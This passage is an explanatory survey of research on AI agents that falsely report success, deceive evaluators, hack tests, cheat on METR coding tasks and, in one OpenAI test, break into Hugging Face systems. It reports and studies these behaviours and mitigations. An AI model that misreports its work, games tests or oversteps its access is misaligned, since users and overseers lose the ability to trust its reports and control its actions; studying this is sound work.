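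User complaints show the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports, 10.3 percent of those it studied, as cases where an agent misdescribed its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. People rarely post about work that went smoothly, so the 10.3 percent doesn't measure how often agents misdescribe their work overall.

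### When only the agent can see the result

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The companies' databases showed whether the agent had changed a booking or issued a refund. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer that they had done the job, or 36 percent of the failures and about 6 percent of all the conversations.

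False claims made up nearly half of the failures for the airline and the shop, but only 3 percent for the phone company. At the airline and the shop, only the agent could change the records. The phone company's simulated customers could check the result themselves, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani did not conclude that it had, because the study included only one such company, with 15 false claims, and its tasks differed in other ways.

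False claims also varied widely by model, accounting for 13 percent of failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 79 percent of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In a second set of tests, agents that used apps for payments, music and shopping falsely claimed success in 76 percent of the failures in which they stated a result. These agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two types of agent that always reported success when they finished.

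Many companies use another AI model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer service conversations. He scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. None scored above 0.65, even when given a full description of what the agent was supposed to do. The judges took confident wording as evidence of success.

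A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to spot words that tended to accompany false claims, did better than the AI judges. If a company reviewed the tenth of conversations that this program rated most suspicious, it would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best AI judge. But about half of the program's warnings would be false alarms, and it worked less well on a type of business that wasn't in its training examples.

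*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) looked at what six models wrote after something went wrong. The models falsely reported success in 22.8 percent of responses and invented details in 28.3 percent. Among the first three models tested, the rate reached 85 percent in scenarios that forced a choice, but was close to zero in neutral or urgent ones. The scenarios also involved different tasks, so the forced choice may not explain the whole difference. If the choices gave the models no way to report a failure, they were in much the same position as Lavelle's intelligence analysts, whose form had no entry for hostile radar.

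### Mistakes, habits and deception

It is even harder to establish whether an AI agent knew its report was wrong than whether a soldier did. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical environments that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, but the test couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

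Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, designed a scenario that comes closer to falsification. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes giving the model one tool for taking measurements and another for reporting them to an auditor. The testers check whether the model misreports the measurements to stop regulators from shutting down the organisation it works for. Because the model can see the true measurements, a false report is harder to excuse as a misjudgement.

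Apollo Research found that o3 acted deceptively 5.12 percent of the time across all its scenarios, and GPT-5 2.46 percent. The rate for a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful was 28.36 percent, which suggests that the rest of GPT-5's training greatly reduced deception. The scenarios gave the models a reason to deceive, so these rates don't show how often people encounter deception in ordinary use.

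### What the system cards report

AI companies describe the abilities and risks of new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted during coding tasks, though this remained uncommon. According to the news site Forkast, the card also reports that the model claimed in a research draft to have computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

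An AI agent can give a correct answer and still misreport how it got there. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then told users it had searched the web. This made up most of the deceptive behaviour OpenAI found in the model after its release.

Anthropic, another AI company, gives its models programming problems that are impossible to solve honestly, so any pass is a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, puts that model's hacking rate at 37.5 percent, or 20 percent when the model was told not to hack. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. In similar tests of operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 had a rate of 24 percent without the instruction and 31.6 percent with it, so the instruction seemed to backfire.

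Newer models may be improving. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, though the flags cover much more than false reports. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct, so some of the decrease could be due to misconduct going undetected. But most of the evidence about Astra's reasoning came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, and other tests also found Astra better behaved.

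### METR's three answers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. For instance, in one task the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

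| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these figures is reliable, as METR stressed. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure could underrate the model. Counting those attempts as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. As with the tanks in Kosovo, the result depended mostly on what the people counting accepted as a success.

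METR concluded from other test scores that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond its rivals'. It also noted that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions but advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Training and tools for honest reports

In 2025, OpenAI published work on "confessions", a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to disclose its own misbehaviour in a separate report. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, points out that this requires training and that the disclosure comes only after the misbehaviour. The method also seems unlikely to help with honest mistakes, since a model that wrongly concludes it has fixed a bug has no misbehaviour to disclose.

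Anthropic took models that generate statements they believe to be false and compared ways of making them more honest. The best methods were training them further on general examples that discourage deception and prompting them to be honest. Models that researchers made dishonest for an experiment may be easier or harder to correct than models that learned to overstate their work in ordinary training.

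Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. Suppose three agents do identical work, and one overstates it, one describes it accurately and one hedges so much that the user learns almost nothing. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. Penalising only false claims would favour the agent that says as little as possible and so encourage suppression, as when the captain left the enemy at the ford out of the morning report.

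This kind of scoring needs a good way to find false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87 percent of them, and 91 percent of its warnings were correct. An AI model they simply asked to look for false claims found 60 percent. But they caution that training a model against an imperfect detector may teach the model to evade it instead of reporting honestly. They have not yet tested whether their feedback makes agents more honest.

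Gomez tried giving agents a better option than cheating when a task goes wrong. She used nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 attempts per condition. She counted an attempt as a hack if the agent altered the tests or wrote in a fixed answer instead of solving the problem.

| What the agents received | Attempts with a hack |
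|---|---|
| Neither measure | 23.6 percent |
| A tool for reporting faults to an independent authority | 15.0 percent |
| A written policy against hacking | 9.7 percent |
| Both the tool and the policy | 5.3 percent |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking. The share of problems that the models solved stayed at about half, so they weren't just giving up. A brief instruction without the tool or the policy document reduced hacking only to 16.9 percent.

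The measures didn't work equally well for every model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with either measure alone than with neither, and improved only with both. The experiment also used a small sample of nine problems, whose hacking rates without either measure ranged from 2.5 to 77.5 percent. It shows that agents can be steered to report a faulty test, but it didn't measure whether their other reports became more accurate.

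### How far the comparison with soldiers goes

Gomez compares her reporting tool to whistleblowing channels for people. Manheim and Garrabrant meant their account of Goodhart's law to apply to public policy and AI. Neither work is about soldiers, so the closer parallels with the military cases are analogies rather than research findings.

The clearest parallel is that both militaries and AI training reward proxies for success. Training that rewards passing tests produces models that pass more tests, much as rewarding body counts produced higher counts, whether or not the work has improved.

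Checking also takes a lot of work in both cases. A programmer who uses an agent to save time loses much of that time if he has to retrace everything it did. The phone company's customers, however, could easily check the agent's work, much as a neighbouring unit can see whether a ford is clear.

Impossible demands may matter for agents too. Gomez describes a 2026 cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which agents were given tasks that were impossible as set up. Instead of reporting this, they looked for workarounds and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the agents' discussions with one another. OpenAI later listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. American company commanders who had more required training than they could finish also lacked a safe way to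 report it.

The commanders, however, were worried about their careers. An agent has no promotion to lose and no comrades to protect, and nothing in these studies shows that it fears its user. An officer inflates a report because he expects to benefit later, but an agent may make a false claim because similar claims scored well in training, even though nobody is scoring it now. If so, a user can't fix the problem by changing the rewards, as a general could, although instructions and a reporting tool may help. The developer can retrain the model, which would change every copy at once. But a bad habit from training can also appear in every copy, whereas a unit that files false reports may still include someone like Thompson or Ridenhour.

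AI agents are easier to investigate than soldiers. Their software records the commands they ran and the results they received, so investigators don't have to persuade anyone to testify. Researchers can also restore the starting conditions and run the same task again. Gomez ran each problem 40 times under each set of conditions. Investigators cannot repeat a patrol this way to measure how often a sergeant reports truthfully.

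Someone still has to read the records, which can be very long. Companies often use AI judges to read them, but confident wording can mislead these judges. Some claims also can't be settled from the records alone. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work.
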